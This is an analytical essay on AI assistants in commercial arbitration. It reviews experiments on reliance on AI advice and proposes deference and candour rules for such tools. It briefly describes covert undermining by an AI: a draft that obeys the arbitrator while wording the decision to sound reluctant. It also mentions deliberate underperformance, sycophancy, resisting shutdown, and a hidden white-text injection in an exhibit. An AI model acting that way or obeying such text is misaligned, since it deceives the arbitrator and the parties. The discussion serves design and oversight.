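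The method is more promising for the narrower task of checking AI summaries for slant. An institution could ask several experienced arbitrators to compare pairs of summaries of the same file, without telling them how the checking model had ranked the summaries, and use their choices to correct the model. A few hundred comparisons are affordable, and nobody would have to treat past awards as the truth.

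### From test cases to arbitration files

Tests on real commercial or investment arbitration files are hard to find because the files are mostly confidential. The AAA has compared its system with completed construction cases, but this was a developer testing its own system. Court cases between businesses are the nearest public substitute. *ALARB* (2025) tested models on 1,329 Arabic legal cases and found that two of them applied the relevant rules successfully in about 75% of cases. According to the paper, commercial verdicts often involve calculating a sum, so a model can identify the right winner and still get the amount wrong. The paper also found signs that large amounts of legal text confused the weaker models.

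Real files are longer than the texts used in these experiments. The Czech experiment used a short scenario and Suttle and Lillis used five-paragraph summaries, whereas the refrigeration file runs to 600 pages and contains documents that contradict each other. A model whose answer is unaffected by a party's name in a five-paragraph summary might still overlook the respondent's best exhibit on page 412 of a full file. Most of the experiments also used general models without the search functions and hidden instructions of a commercial legal product. The results may therefore overstate how often such a product would invent cases, and they cannot reveal a bias introduced by a supplier's instructions.

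A system can match human decisions without good legal reasoning. *DRAssist* (2025) describes an older algorithm that predicted 83% of individual votes on the US Supreme Court using only the other eight justices' votes and the voting record, with no information about the content of the cases.

Similarly, a consistent model can still be wrong. One that always finds the notice late will give the same answer whatever the parties' names, the order of the briefs or the language of the question, even when the notice was in time. Researchers can catch this error by changing the date of the e-mail, because the right answer then changes too. They cannot check in this way whether a model is right about the e-mail being clear enough to count as notice, because competent arbitrators would disagree about how clear it must be.

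## Experiments on people: how AI advice and drafts affect human decisions

A model's mistake affects an award only if the arbitrator misses it. Every guideline and the AAA's procedure for its AI Arbitrator rely on human review to catch such mistakes. Experiments on judges, doctors, students and members of the public suggest that people reject a lot of wrong advice, but that it still affects their decisions and that the obvious remedies help less than hoped.

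People miss errors without AI too. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an audit of 100 debt collection cases in which a California court had granted judgment against defendants who did not respond. Thirty-seven contained errors that needed correcting before judgment, four contained inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum, and four had defects serious enough that the court should not have granted judgment. No defendant was there to point the errors out. In arbitration there are usually two opposing parties who can point out errors, but they rarely see an AI summary or draft.

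### Three results that look alike

Experiments often report that people "followed" an AI's advice, which can mean several things. Suppose the law governing the refrigeration contract clearly treats an e-mail like the one of 9 March as written notice. If the tool gives that answer and the arbitrator adopts it, the outcome is good. But this shows little about how well the arbitrator reviewed the answer, because an arbitrator who accepted every answer from the tool would have done the same.

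If an AI tool wrongly classifies an e-mail as not being a notice and the arbitrator adopts that answer, the arbitrator's review has failed. Experiments can detect this failure only if they include wrong advice, so some researchers plant errors.

Advice can also change the reasons for a decision without changing the outcome. The arbitrator might decide for the buyer because the seller sent a technician, then sign a draft that relies on a general rule about e-mails. The buyer wins either way, and an experiment that counts only outcomes would record no effect. Yet the award now contains reasons that the arbitrator did not use and perhaps never tested. The arbitrator in the Quebec case described something similar when he said that he had reached his own conclusion and then had a tool add authorities. (A change of reasons can be harmless if the arbitrator finds a better argument in the draft,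 checks it and is persuaded.)

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with its help. That average includes both the answers that the model's advice corrected and those it made worse, so it doesn't show how often bad advice misled the physicians. An arbitral institution that measured only average accuracy could adopt a tool that improves most awards but makes the rest worse.

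### Anchoring among arbitrators

Psychologists documented the influence of a first figure on later estimates long before language models existed. Rachlinski and Wistrich, a law professor and a federal magistrate judge, illustrate this effect by asking whether the average law review article of 2012 contained more or fewer than 11,432,839 words. Nobody believes the figure, but thinking about it tends to affect people's estimates. An AI tool's proposal of €250,000 in damages is far more believable, so an arbitrator has less reason to dismiss it.

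The evidence suggests that experience and careful selection do not protect arbitrators from such errors. Helm, Wistrich and Rachlinski (2016), in *Are Arbitrators Human?*, tested elite arbitrators who specialise in commercial disputes. According to Indisputably's *Article Asks Whether Arbitrators are Human*, they performed about the same as judges in experiments designed to detect common cognitive errors and too much reliance on intuition. *Inside the Arbitrator's Mind*, by Franck, van Aaken and colleagues, reports the first experiments on how international arbitrators decide hypothetical cases. None of this work involved AI advice, but it gives no reason to assume that arbitrators are immune to problems that affect judges.

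### Experts and planted errors

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score, which the experts could revise. They randomly labelled the score as a human's or an AI's. When the score was too harsh, the gap between the revised mark and the objective rating was 22% larger under the AI label. Only the label differed, so the label itself made the experts correct less. It had no such effect when the score was too lenient, so a general trust in machines does not fully explain the result.

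In six experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore found that lay people gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm than to advice they thought came from a person. The tasks included estimating quantities and forecasting the popularity of songs, so a lawyer might behave differently when reading a contract.

A full draft gives a reviewer much more to check than a score does. In the Polish exam experiment, the models also wrote whole judgments, and *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* reports that these at first seemed legally valid even to the examiners. On closer reading, the examiners found that the reasoning was inconsistent and often had no basis in law. It is encouraging that they caught these faults, but finding faults is an examiner's whole job. An arbitrator working from a fluent draft also has to finish an award, and so may check the draft less closely.

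### Judges who ignore the algorithm

Research on judges and risk scores suggests a different conclusion. Many American courts give judges a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. The first randomised trial of a widely used score, the Public Safety Assessment, ran for 30 months in Dane County, Wisconsin, from 2017 to 2019. The researchers randomly chose the bail cases in which judges received the score.

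*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which used preliminary data, found that the score had little overall effect on decisions. There were signs that it led to more lenient treatment of women whatever their risk, and stricter treatment of men rated as risky. A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Imai, 2024), found that the recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate.

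*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this trial, which covered 1,891 cases, along with other research on risk scores. Judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, which doesn't by itself show heavy reliance. A judge who never saw the recommendation might agree with it almost as often, since the decision and the recommendation both depend on the charges and the defendant's record. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no evidence of over-reliance and report that judges often override the scores. In one laboratory study, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's.

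*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that about half of the practitioners required to use risk assessments complied only formally, often making decisions inconsistent with the tool. It also describes a second trial of the Public Safety Assessment, in Polk County, Iowa, where the score did change decisions. Judges there released more defendants without bail money but also set high bail more often, with no matching change in reoffending.

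Evidence from Virginia is more mixed, and it did not come from a randomised trial. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports on more than 50,000 convictions in Virginia, where software recommends alternatives to jail for low-risk offenders. A recommendation raised an offender's chance of avoiding jail by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. But an earlier Virginia study that Nielsen and colleagues describe found no fall in the overall imprisonment rate. Both findings could be right if judges became harsher towards offenders who did not get a recommendation.

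A judge can ignore advice without having reviewed it well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm. Those judges were less likely to release defendants with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. An arbitrator also fails the parties by dismissing a correct warning about the technician's visit on the grounds that the system always finds something.

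The null result in Dane County may also depend partly on the experiment's design. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) models how features of an experiment can affect how a judge responds to the predictions. A court that displayed the score differently, or in every case, might see a different effect.

### A chatbot for Pakistani judges

A much larger trial tested a language model in real court work. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It searches Pakistani statutes and judgments and links its answers to the passages it finds. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups: 1,197 received the tool and training in how to use it, 180 received the tool and a general course on technology and law, and 182 received only the general course.

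Districts where a larger share of judges had the tool and the training resolved more cases. At the median share of 20%, a district resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals per resolved case did not rise. These figures come from comparing districts, which is less reliable than comparing the randomised judges directly.

Stable appeal rates are also weak evidence that judges caught the tool's mistakes. A litigant who cannot see the chat may not know there is anything to appeal, and the higher courts had not yet had time to reverse many decisions. People may be satisfied with very light review. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (2026), Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues asked 7,651 people to evaluate decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants considered machine decisions less fair than human ones, but the gap disappeared when a human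 reviewed an algorithm's recommendation, even if the human barely examined it, though in some groups it only narrowed. The participants were observers who had nothing at stake in the decisions.

The Pakistani chat logs are more revealing than the court statistics. Nearly 60% of prompts asked for information about law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge delegated substance, for instance by asking the AI to assess the right decision or write an order with little input. An arbitrator who did this could easily breach the duty to decide personally. The logs do not show how many judgments adopted such answers, but they record what judges did, not just what they would admit in a survey.

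The trial also provides only limited evidence on whether AI changed the reasons judges gave. Detection software classified more of the text as AI-generated after judges received the tool, although the increase among trained judges was statistically uncertain. An AI grader rated their later judgments somewhat better. Two Pakistani lawyers, taken together, agreed with the grader's choices 70.6% of the time, close to the 73.0% rate at which they agreed with each other. None of these measures shows whether a well-written passage reflected the judge's own thinking.

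Training, which took six 90-minute lectures, moved judges towards safer tasks, such as improving text and summarising, and away from open legal questions. It also greatly increased use. Trained judges each submitted about 212 more prompts than the group without the tool, compared with 25 more for judges who had the tool but only the general course. Even if training had halved the share of risky prompts, trained judges would have made more risky requests in total, because they submitted more than eight times as many prompts.

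### Recording a view first

The arbitration guidelines do not specify whether arbitrators should form a view before consulting AI. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of this order with 150 members of the public in Spain. Each participant read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI system assessed two cases correctly and one incorrectly. Participants in one group recorded their own judgments before seeing the AI's assessments, and those in the other group recorded theirs afterwards.

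In the case with the wrong assessment, 66.2% of those who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the AI's answer. The participants who judged first then saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change their answer, after which only 43.2% were right. The other group scored 34.2% at the same step, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. The final answers in this case therefore give weaker support for recording a view first than the initial answers appear to.

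In the judge-first group of 74 people, the number with the right answer fell from 49 to 32. Only ten adopted the AI's wrong answer, and the remaining 32 chose "medium". An arbitrator can compromise in a similar way on damages, by settling on a figure halfway between their own and the tool's, but not on whether a notice was valid. A researcher who counted only complete acceptance of the AI's answer would miss this partial influence.

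A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases gave much the same result. First judgments were again more accurate when people made them before seeing the AI's wrong advice. When the evidence pointed to innocence, people who judged first rated guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for those who had already seen the AI's assessment. After both groups had received the wrong advice, 31.3% of those who judged first were right in all three cases where the advice was wrong, compared with 29.5% of the others.

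Delaying advice can also make people rely less on good advice. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy asked people to watch contestants talking on a television game show and predict whether they would cooperate. An algorithm predicted this significantly better than the viewers did, and viewers relied more on its flags when they saw them before the video than after it. Similarly, seeing correct advice early improved people's judgments in the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, but the benefit disappeared in their second.

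Recording a view first therefore does not protect the final decision on its own. Its main value is that the arbitrator can compare the final answer with the first. If the arbitrator wrote "valid notice" on Monday and signed the opposite on Friday, they should be able to find a reason for the change in the file. Agudo and colleagues suggest using AI for a second opinion and having another person or a committee examine any disagreement. A three-member tribunal can do this among its own members, but a sole arbitrator has nobody to ask. Recording an honest first view also takes time, because the arbitrator must read the important documents before the tool summarises them.

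### Citations, confidence figures and warnings

Explanations give the reader something to check, but they can also lead people to accept wrong advice. In the physician experiment, when the physician was wrong and the model was right, a supporting citation raised the share who switched to the right answer from 34% to 77%. But it also cut the share who kept the right answer when the model was wrong, from 92% to 35%.

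On these figures, when a physician and the model disagree and one of them is right, a supporting citation improves the final answers only if the model is right in more than about 57% of such cases. A good model would exceed that threshold, and the physicians did better overall. But the physicians themselves rated whether a source supported the answer. Some may have rated it favourably because the answer had already convinced them, so the citation may not have caused the whole difference.

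An arbitrator who sees a real case cited in a footnote may assume that the proposition it supposedly supports has been checked, even when the proposition is wrong. The tool for reviewing default judgments is better designed because it shows quotations and tables from the case filings beside its recommendations. This makes checking quicker, but the reader still has to notice when a quotation does not support the conclusion.

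How a tool presents its help also affects how much time it saves. Nielsen and colleagues had 206 law students review legal complaints with AI highlighting, a one-sentence AI summary, both or neither. Highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries changed neither speed nor quality. Using both was faster than using neither but slower than highlighting alone. Highlighting also keeps the arbitrator in the original document, where the surrounding text is visible. But readers may overlook an e-mail that isn't highlighted, so the claim that highlighting preserves quality needs testing on files where the AI has missed something important.

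Confidence figures help only if they match the tool's accuracy. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave three chatbots 60 problems on Indian contract law. Meta AI's average stated confidence was 9.1 out of 10, yet it made high-confidence errors in 31.7% of the cases, often by applying rules that an amendment had replaced. The rate was 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT using GPT-5.2. An arbitrator who took Meta AI's "9 out of 10" to mean a 90% chance of being right would have greatly overestimated its accuracy, and the same score from a different product could correspond to a different accuracy.

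General warnings have had little effect. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allows judges to use risk scores only with a set of written cautions. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested these cautions in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, using 878 Americans with jury experience and 50 past cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed people's risk estimates and confidence, but did not change their bail decisions or make them better at identifying who would reoffend. Plainer language and information about the algorithm's low accuracy made essentially no difference. This suggests that the standard chatbot notice that "AI can make mistakes" may also do little. A warning about a particular sentence might work better, since the arbitrator would know what to check.

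In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) propose that a system give advice only when it is likely to help that particular user, and they tested this in a large experiment. The idea is attractive for arbitrators, who could soon start ignoring a tool that comments on every paragraph. But the developer has to predict when advice will help, which is easiest with many past decisions whose right answers are known. Arbitration has no record of whether an award interpreted "written notice" correctly, comparable to a court's record of whether a defendant appeared.

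None of these trials isolated the effect of a built-in delay or of showing the best case for each side. A delay seems unlikely to help if the arbitrator spends it on other work. Showing both cases is more promising, because arbitrators are used to two-sided arguments and because it would remind them of facts such as the technician's visit. But it could also make a weak case look stronger than it is.

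### How far the results carry over to arbitrators

The finding that judges often override risk scores is poor evidence that arbitrators will resist a well-written award drafted by AI. A judge can ignore a score without any effort, while an arbitrator who rejects a 30-page draft has to write another one. A score also comes without reasons, so a judge cannot use it as the text of a decision.

Students and lay people may also respond differently from professionals. Agudo and colleagues justify using members of the public by citing research in which lay people and professionals behaved alike. But in the war crimes experiment that Posner and Saran later repeated with GPT-4o, precedent clearly affected students' decisions and had no significant effect on judges' decisions. Professional experience can change how people respond to legal material, and not always for the better.

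An experienced arbitrator has reasons to be more careful than these participants. The parties pay for their judgment, future appointments depend on reputation, and the duty to decide is personal. But wrong advice affected Agudo's participants even though they could quickly check it against five to seven short witness statements that all pointed the same way. An arbitrator checking advice against the refrigeration file would have 600 pages to read. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note research suggesting that workload affects how people respond to decision aids, so a conscientious arbitrator with three hearings that month may check less than usual. Arbitrators also rarely learn that they decided wrongly, so it is hard for them to learn which of a tool's answers to trust.

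Wrong advice would probably affect some arbitrators, but these experiments cannot establish how many. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds that there is not yet a body of evidence for deciding how far to rely on legal AI. According to Stanford Law School's *Stanford RegLab and Colorado Labor Department Receive Award for AI Adjudication Tool*, researchers in Colorado ran a randomised trial with real adjudicators and historical cases. An arbitral institution could get better evidence by running a similar trial with closed files, giving some arbitrators a draft in favour of the claimant and others a draft in favour of the respondent.

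## How an assistant should defer to the arbitrator

An arbitrator who reviews AI output will miss some mistakes, so what the tool produces in the first place matters a lot. A developer can influence this by deciding what the tool offers unasked, what it provides only on request and what it refuses to do.

Aceris Law's *Can Arbitrators Ask Artificial Intelligence for Its View on Legal Issues?* (2026) usefully distinguishes between requests that are close to ordinary research, such as asking for authorities on limitation clauses or arguments against a tentative interpretation, and requests that ask the system to decide, such as "Which party has the stronger argument?"

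### Rules for each task

The table applies this distinction to the tasks, from searching to drafting reasons. A dagger marks a rule with a published basis. The other rules are proposals inferred from the three duties and from the experiments on models and people.

| Task | By default | Only on request | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Returns every match and lists the files it could not read | Looks for law outside the record and marks it as new to the parties† | Dropping a document as irrelevant without listing it |
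| Summary | Gives both sides' positions on each issue, with a link for every fact | Summarises one side's case under a heading that makes this clear | Presenting a selection as the whole file† |
| Chronology and issue list | Lists events with their sources and marks disputed dates | Suggests issues that the parties did not raise | Recording a disputed event as settled |
| Testing of arguments | Nothing | Gives objections to either side's case or to the arbitrator's tentative view† | Attributing a new argument to a party |
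| Proposed outcome | Nothing | Compares its answer with the arbitrator's recorded view | Naming a winner before the arbitrator has recorded a view |
| Draft reasons | Nothing | Drafts from the arbitrator's outline of the decision† | Writing reasons for an outcome nobody has chosen |

The rule on outside law follows SVAMC's Guideline 7, and the rule on selections follows Ciarb's warning that arbitrators must consider all the arguments and exhibits. The rule on objections comes from Aceris Law's distinction, and the rule on outlines comes from an example by Rodríguez. All four sources address arbitrators, so a developer must make some inferences to apply even these rules to a tool.

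### A view on the merits

A tool can have good reasons to refuse when an arbitrator asks who should win. The answer can anchor the arbitrator, and Aceris Law warns that a plausible answer may reinforce a first impression even where the legal reasoning is weak. Some arbitrators also need both parties' consent. According to Aceris, a March 2026 opinion of the National Academy of Arbitrators, which covers labour disputes, requires it if AI assists in any decision-making function.

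But if the tool refuses to give a view, the arbitrator can open a general chatbot in another window, as the refrigeration arbitrator did, and get an answer with no links to the file and no usable record. The arbitrator also loses an independent second opinion. And a tool that never states a view may still favour one side in its summaries, where the bias is harder to dispute.

If an arbitrator asks which party should win, the tool should, on balance, answer if the tribunal has told the parties that it may use the tool this way and the arbitrator has already recorded a provisional view. The answer should identify the point it depends on, such as whether a "written notice" has to allege a breach of contract, and cite the best document against its conclusion. The arbitrator can then check that point in the contract, which they couldn't do if the tool answered only "the buyer, 70%".

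No guideline requires the tool to wait for the arbitrator's provisional view before answering, and such a rule has weaknesses. In the Spanish experiments, people who judged first made better initial judgments, but their final answers were not clearly better. A busy arbitrator could type "late" as a provisional view just to unlock the tool's answer. Writing a view down may also make the arbitrator more stubborn when the tool is right.

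It is still worthwhile for the tool to wait until the arbitrator has recorded a first view, because otherwise the arbitrator has nothing to compare with the tool's. The tool could ask for a sentence of reasons and the two documents that matter most, which takes a few minutes for an arbitrator who has read the file but is awkward for one who hasn't. It should also accept "undecided" as a valid answer. An undecided arbitrator is the most likely to adopt the tool's answer, so the tool should give the best argument for each side and say that it is withholding its conclusion. On a three-member tribunal, all three arbitrators should record a view before any of them sees the tool's. Otherwise the chair could present the tool's answer in deliberations as their own.

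### Drafts and authorities

Two good drafts from a language model, one for each outcome, are little help in deciding which outcome is right, though an arbitrator might reasonably ask for them to see which is more convincing. Writers can discover that a conclusion is weak when they get stuck trying to justify it, but a language model seldom gets stuck and will usually produce a smooth paragraph for either side.

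The assistant would do better to list the finding that would be hardest to justify under each outcome. If the buyer wins, the arbitrator has to explain how an e-mail asking for a repair satisfied the notice clause. If the seller wins, the arbitrator has to explain why the seller sent a technician in response to something that was not a notice. The arbitrator can then try to write both explanations.

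Once the arbitrator has decided, the objection to an AI draft is much weaker. Rodríguez finds no apparent breach of the mandate if an arbitrator decides alone, outlines the decision and supervises AI in writing a first draft, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. He calls the issue controversial, though. Institutions' guidance on human secretaries also differs. Aceris Law reports that under guidance in London secretaries may prepare first drafts of awards with the parties' approval, while under the ICC's note arbitrators are expected to draft their decisions personally. A supplier could let the arbitrator select the rules that apply to the case, then turn drafting off if those rules forbid it.

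An outline as brief as "Seller wins, notice late" states an outcome but leaves the tool to supply the reasons. The tool should ask the arbitrator for a finding and a reason on each issue, and leave a marked gap wherever the arbitrator has given none. If the tool filled the gap itself, it would save time, but the award would contain a reason the arbitrator never had.

Lawyers often add footnotes last, and the Quebec arbitrator said he had asked a tool to find authorities for reasons he had already written. Even a tool that never invents a case can mislead an arbitrator this way, because a request for support tends to produce only support. The tool should instead search for the legal question, return cases on both sides and show the relevant passage in each. If it finds nothing, it should report that and leave the sentence without a footnote.

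Sometimes the search turns up an important case that neither party cited. The tool should mark it as new and draft a short, neutral question to both sides, so that they can comment before the arbitrator relies on it.

### Unequal instructions

Suppose the refrigeration arbitrator asks the tool to draft an order giving the buyer 21 days to answer a witness statement and the seller seven days to answer a similar one. The difference may be a typing error, and the arbitrator could read a warning in a few seconds. Article 18 of the Model Law requires equal treatment, and with only seven days the seller may lose the chance to answer properly.

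But the difference could be deliberate, for instance because the buyer's witness is in hospital. Equal treatment does not require identical deadlines, and arbitrators will soon ignore a tool that objects to every difference. If the log shows that the arbitrator dismissed a warning, the losing party could also use it to challenge the award. That risk is a poor reason for the tool to stay silent, because silence would protect the arbitrator at the expense of the party with the short deadline.

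The tool should state the difference in deadlines once, without calling it unfair: "This order gives the buyer 21 days and the seller seven." If the arbitrator confirms the deadlines, the tool should draft the order.

The tool doesn't need to warn an arbitrator who asks for one-sided research. An arbitrator who asks for every weakness in the seller's case is testing it, as careful arbitrators do. The tool should do the work thoroughly, label the result as one-sided and offer to examine the buyer's case in the same way.

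### Candour after the arbitrator has decided

Deference and candour conflict when the tool finds something that counts against the arbitrator's decision. The tool should report contrary authority and errors, accept being overruled, and then write the arbitrator's decision as well as it would have written the opposite one.

In the refrigeration case, the arbitrator might type, "The notice was late. Draft the section on that basis." The tool replies that the buyer's e-mail of 9 March arrived within the 14 days and that a technician came two days later. It links to both documents and asks whether the section should deal with them. The arbitrator answers, "I have read them. The clause requires a formal notice, and the buyer only asked for a repair in the e-mail. Go ahead."

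A deferential draft could read: "The buyer relies on its e-mail of 9 March, which reached the seller in time. The e-mail asked for a repair but did not give the formal notice the clause requires. The seller's decision to send a technician does not change this." The buyer can see why it lost and that the arbitrator considered its best evidence.

An assistant could also follow the same instruction in a way that undermines it, by writing: "Although the e-mail of 9 March plainly told the seller of the defect, and the seller acted on it at once, the tribunal feels bound to conclude that no formal notice was given." This draft reaches the result the arbitrator wanted, but "plainly" and "feels bound" make the decision sound reluctant and wrong. A tired arbitrator might sign it, or begin to doubt a sound conclusion because the paragraph reads badly. A draft that left out the technician would also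 misrepresent the decision, by making it look easier than it was.

After the arbitrator overrules it, the tool should raise the point again only if it finds something new. For example, if the seller's own service manager had described the e-mail as "the customer's notice" in a witness statement, the arbitrator would want to know, even halfway through the draft.

Plain factual errors need a firmer rule. The arbitrator can overrule the tool on what the e-mail meant, but not on when it was sent. If the arbitrator asks for a sentence dating it 19 March, which would put it outside the 14 days, the tool should point to the date on the document and leave the date in the sentence blank unless the arbitrator identifies another source. The arbitrator still makes the decision and can always type the date in.

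### Links, equal space and logs

Links should lead to the exact passage so that the arbitrator can check a statement quickly. Opening a 90-page exhibit and looking for the passage is almost as slow as searching without a link. The tool should also separate what a document contains from what a party claims it means. For example, "the e-mail asks the seller to send someone" is a fact the tool can link to, while "the e-mail gave notice" is the buyer's argument.

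An assistant should give the parties the same word limit when it describes their positions, but not when it assesses them. If each side gets up to 150 words on the notice issue, a party doesn't get a longer summary just because it filed a longer brief. Giving both sides equal space in the assessment would make a hopeless argument look respectable. Summaries of simple arguments should be shorter than the limit, since padding them helps nobody.

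A log has to satisfy two people who want different things. A party wants to know what the tool did, and the arbitrator wants to keep the deliberations secret. The tool could keep two records:

1. An open record lists the tool and its version, the date and broad type of each task, the documents processed and any it could not read. The tribunal could give this to the parties.
2. A sealed record holds the prompts, the answers, the provisional views and the warnings. Only the arbitrator can open it, unless a court orders otherwise.

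The open record would also contain a digital fingerprint of each sealed entry. This short code is calculated from the entry's text and changes if a single letter does. If a party later alleged that the tool had decided the notice issue, the arbitrator could reveal one entry, such as a provisional view dated 2 May, and keep the others sealed. Anyone could then check that the revealed entry had not changed since. The institution should hold a dated copy of the open record so that the arbitrator could not rewrite both records afterwards.

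If an entry is a single word such as "late", a party can identify it from its fingerprint by calculating the fingerprints of "late" and "valid" and seeing which one matches. The program should therefore add a long random string to each entry before fingerprinting it. The open record should also number the entries, since an arbitrator could otherwise write one provisional view for each outcome and reveal only the one that matched the award.

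Task descriptions in the open record should be no more specific than "testing of arguments", because a description such as "tested the seller's argument" would lead both sides to speculate.

### When the tool should abstain

An assistant should sometimes refer a question to a person instead of answering it. As a basic rule, it should answer only if the expected loss from an error is lower than the loss from referral, or *p* × *C* < *r*, where *p* is the chance that the tool is wrong, *C* is the loss from a mistake and *r* is the loss from referral.

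Suppose the date on the technician's report is smudged. Finding the original takes the arbitrator three minutes, worth €20 at €400 an hour, and a wrong date would cost the parties €5,000 on average. The tool should answer only if its chance of error is below 0.4% (20 divided by 5,000). If the arbitrator would also misread the date 1% of the time, referring the question to them costs €70 (20 plus 1% of 5,000), and the threshold rises to 1.4%. If a mistake about some other detail would cost only €50, the tool could answer even with a 30% chance of error, though it should mark the answer as uncertain.

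The rule suits questions of fact because someone can check the answers. A developer can test the tool on thousands of dates and measure how often it is wrong when it reports 99% confidence. This testing is essential because the chatbots tested on Indian contract law were often wrong when they were confident.

Weighing the tool's chance of error against the cost of referral works badly for contested judgments. Suppose 60 of 100 competent arbitrators would accept an e-mail as notice and 40 would not. There is no agreed answer to compare the tool's answer with, so siding with the majority does not give it a 40% chance of error. The arbitrator's time is also not a cost to avoid here, as it would be for deciphering a smudged date, because the parties are paying for the arbitrator's judgment on the notice clause. The tool should leave such questions to the arbitrator, whatever its confidence level.

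An assistant can also create bias by abstaining. Suppose a tool reads Korean handwriting poorly, so it leaves 15% of a Korean seller's exhibits unsummarised but only 2% of the buyer's English ones. Each omission may be correct, but the seller will appear to have less evidence. The summary should therefore begin with a list of the omitted documents, grouped by the party that filed them.

### What developers' documents require

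Suppliers often build legal tools on general models, and the companies that make these models publish documents describing how they should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, and then the user's. Under the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), the model should obey developers and users unless their instructions fall into specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer.

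OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* comes close to the neutrality an arbitrator needs by stating that the model should help users make their own decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. But users and developers can override most of the guidelines. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists the rule about taking an objective point of view at the user level, so a user can switch it off. That is sensible for someone who wants a campaign speech, but an arbitrator has no right to waive a party's equal treatment. The supplier of an arbitration tool should therefore make neutrality between the parties a rule that the arbitrator's instructions cannot change.

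OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. The same reasoning applies to justice in an arbitration, because a tool designed to pursue the just result would have a reason to steer any arbitrator it disagreed with.

Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 is stricter about human control. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) reports that models must never resist correction or shutdown, or hide information from human auditors, and that they must fail a task rather than meaningfully violate the code. *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) adds that they must communicate in ways people can understand.

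The draft's rule that the content of files carries no authority by default, as Hennis describes it, is especially useful for arbitration. A party could hide a line of white text in an exhibit telling any AI system to describe that party's evidence as stronger. A tool that follows Microsoft's rule would treat the line as part of the document, and should also show it to the arbitrator. The rule on auditors needs more care, because an auditor employed by the supplier should not be able to read a tribunal's deliberations. Auditors could usually work from the open record and invented test cases.

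In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be even-handed like a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, and warns against false balance. It also asks Claude not to undermine human oversight. Claude may object openly or decline a task, but it should not deliberately do weaker work while pretending otherwise. Of the three companies' documents, this one comes closest to ruling out the draft that made the arbitrator sound reluctant.

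These documents describe intentions. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of models against their developers' own published rules, points out that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's specification. In September, Microsoft was not yet using its draft in training, and Hennis notes that the code covers Microsoft's own models but not others it hosts. He advises buyers to treat such a code as evidence rather than a control. An arbitrator could use the code to ask a supplier which model the product runs on and which of the developer's defaults the supplier has changed.

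### The case for letting AI decide

Some scholars think parties should be free to do without a human decision. In *Don't Kill the Baby! The Case for AI in Arbitration*, Broyde and Mei (2024) argue that the Federal Arbitration Act, the main US statute on arbitration, lets parties appoint an AI system as arbitrator by contract, whether or not the law regards the system as a person.

Broyde and Mei base their argument on consent. The parties may choose a standard of fairness that differs from a court's. If informed adults want a fast, cheap decision from a machine, they argue, its lack of empathy or risk of discrimination gives outsiders no grounds to forbid it. They acknowledge that much computer science research favours AI that supports people over AI that replaces them, but they leave that choice to the parties. They also see arbitration as a good place to experiment, because early cases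 would provide data for comparing AI with human arbitrators. Arbitration by humans alone might eventually exist alongside a system that combines humans and AI.

An assistant should defer to the arbitrator because the parties chose the arbitrator to decide. That reason doesn't apply if two companies choose the AI instead. An assistant that insists on a human decision in that case is frustrating their agreement.

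Parts of the argument are weaker. Broyde and Mei define AI in arbitration partly by its ability to deliver results satisfactory to the parties, but the losing party is rarely satisfied, even with a correct decision. They respond to worries about bias by rightly noting that it often originates with humans, but a biased arbitrator hears a limited number of cases, while a popular model could repeat the same bias in thousands. A party can also hardly give informed consent without knowing how the system performs on disputes like its own. Finally, the US statute does not bind a foreign court asked to enforce the award.

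Their argument also doesn't justify an arbitrator handing over the decision without the parties' consent. A supplier that offers both AI assistants and AI deciders should therefore keep them separate. The arbitrator should not be able to turn an assistant into a decider by changing a setting. That should require a written agreement from both sides naming the issues the AI will decide, such as the value of the spoiled stock. The award should identify those issues as decided by AI.

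## How deference could be tested

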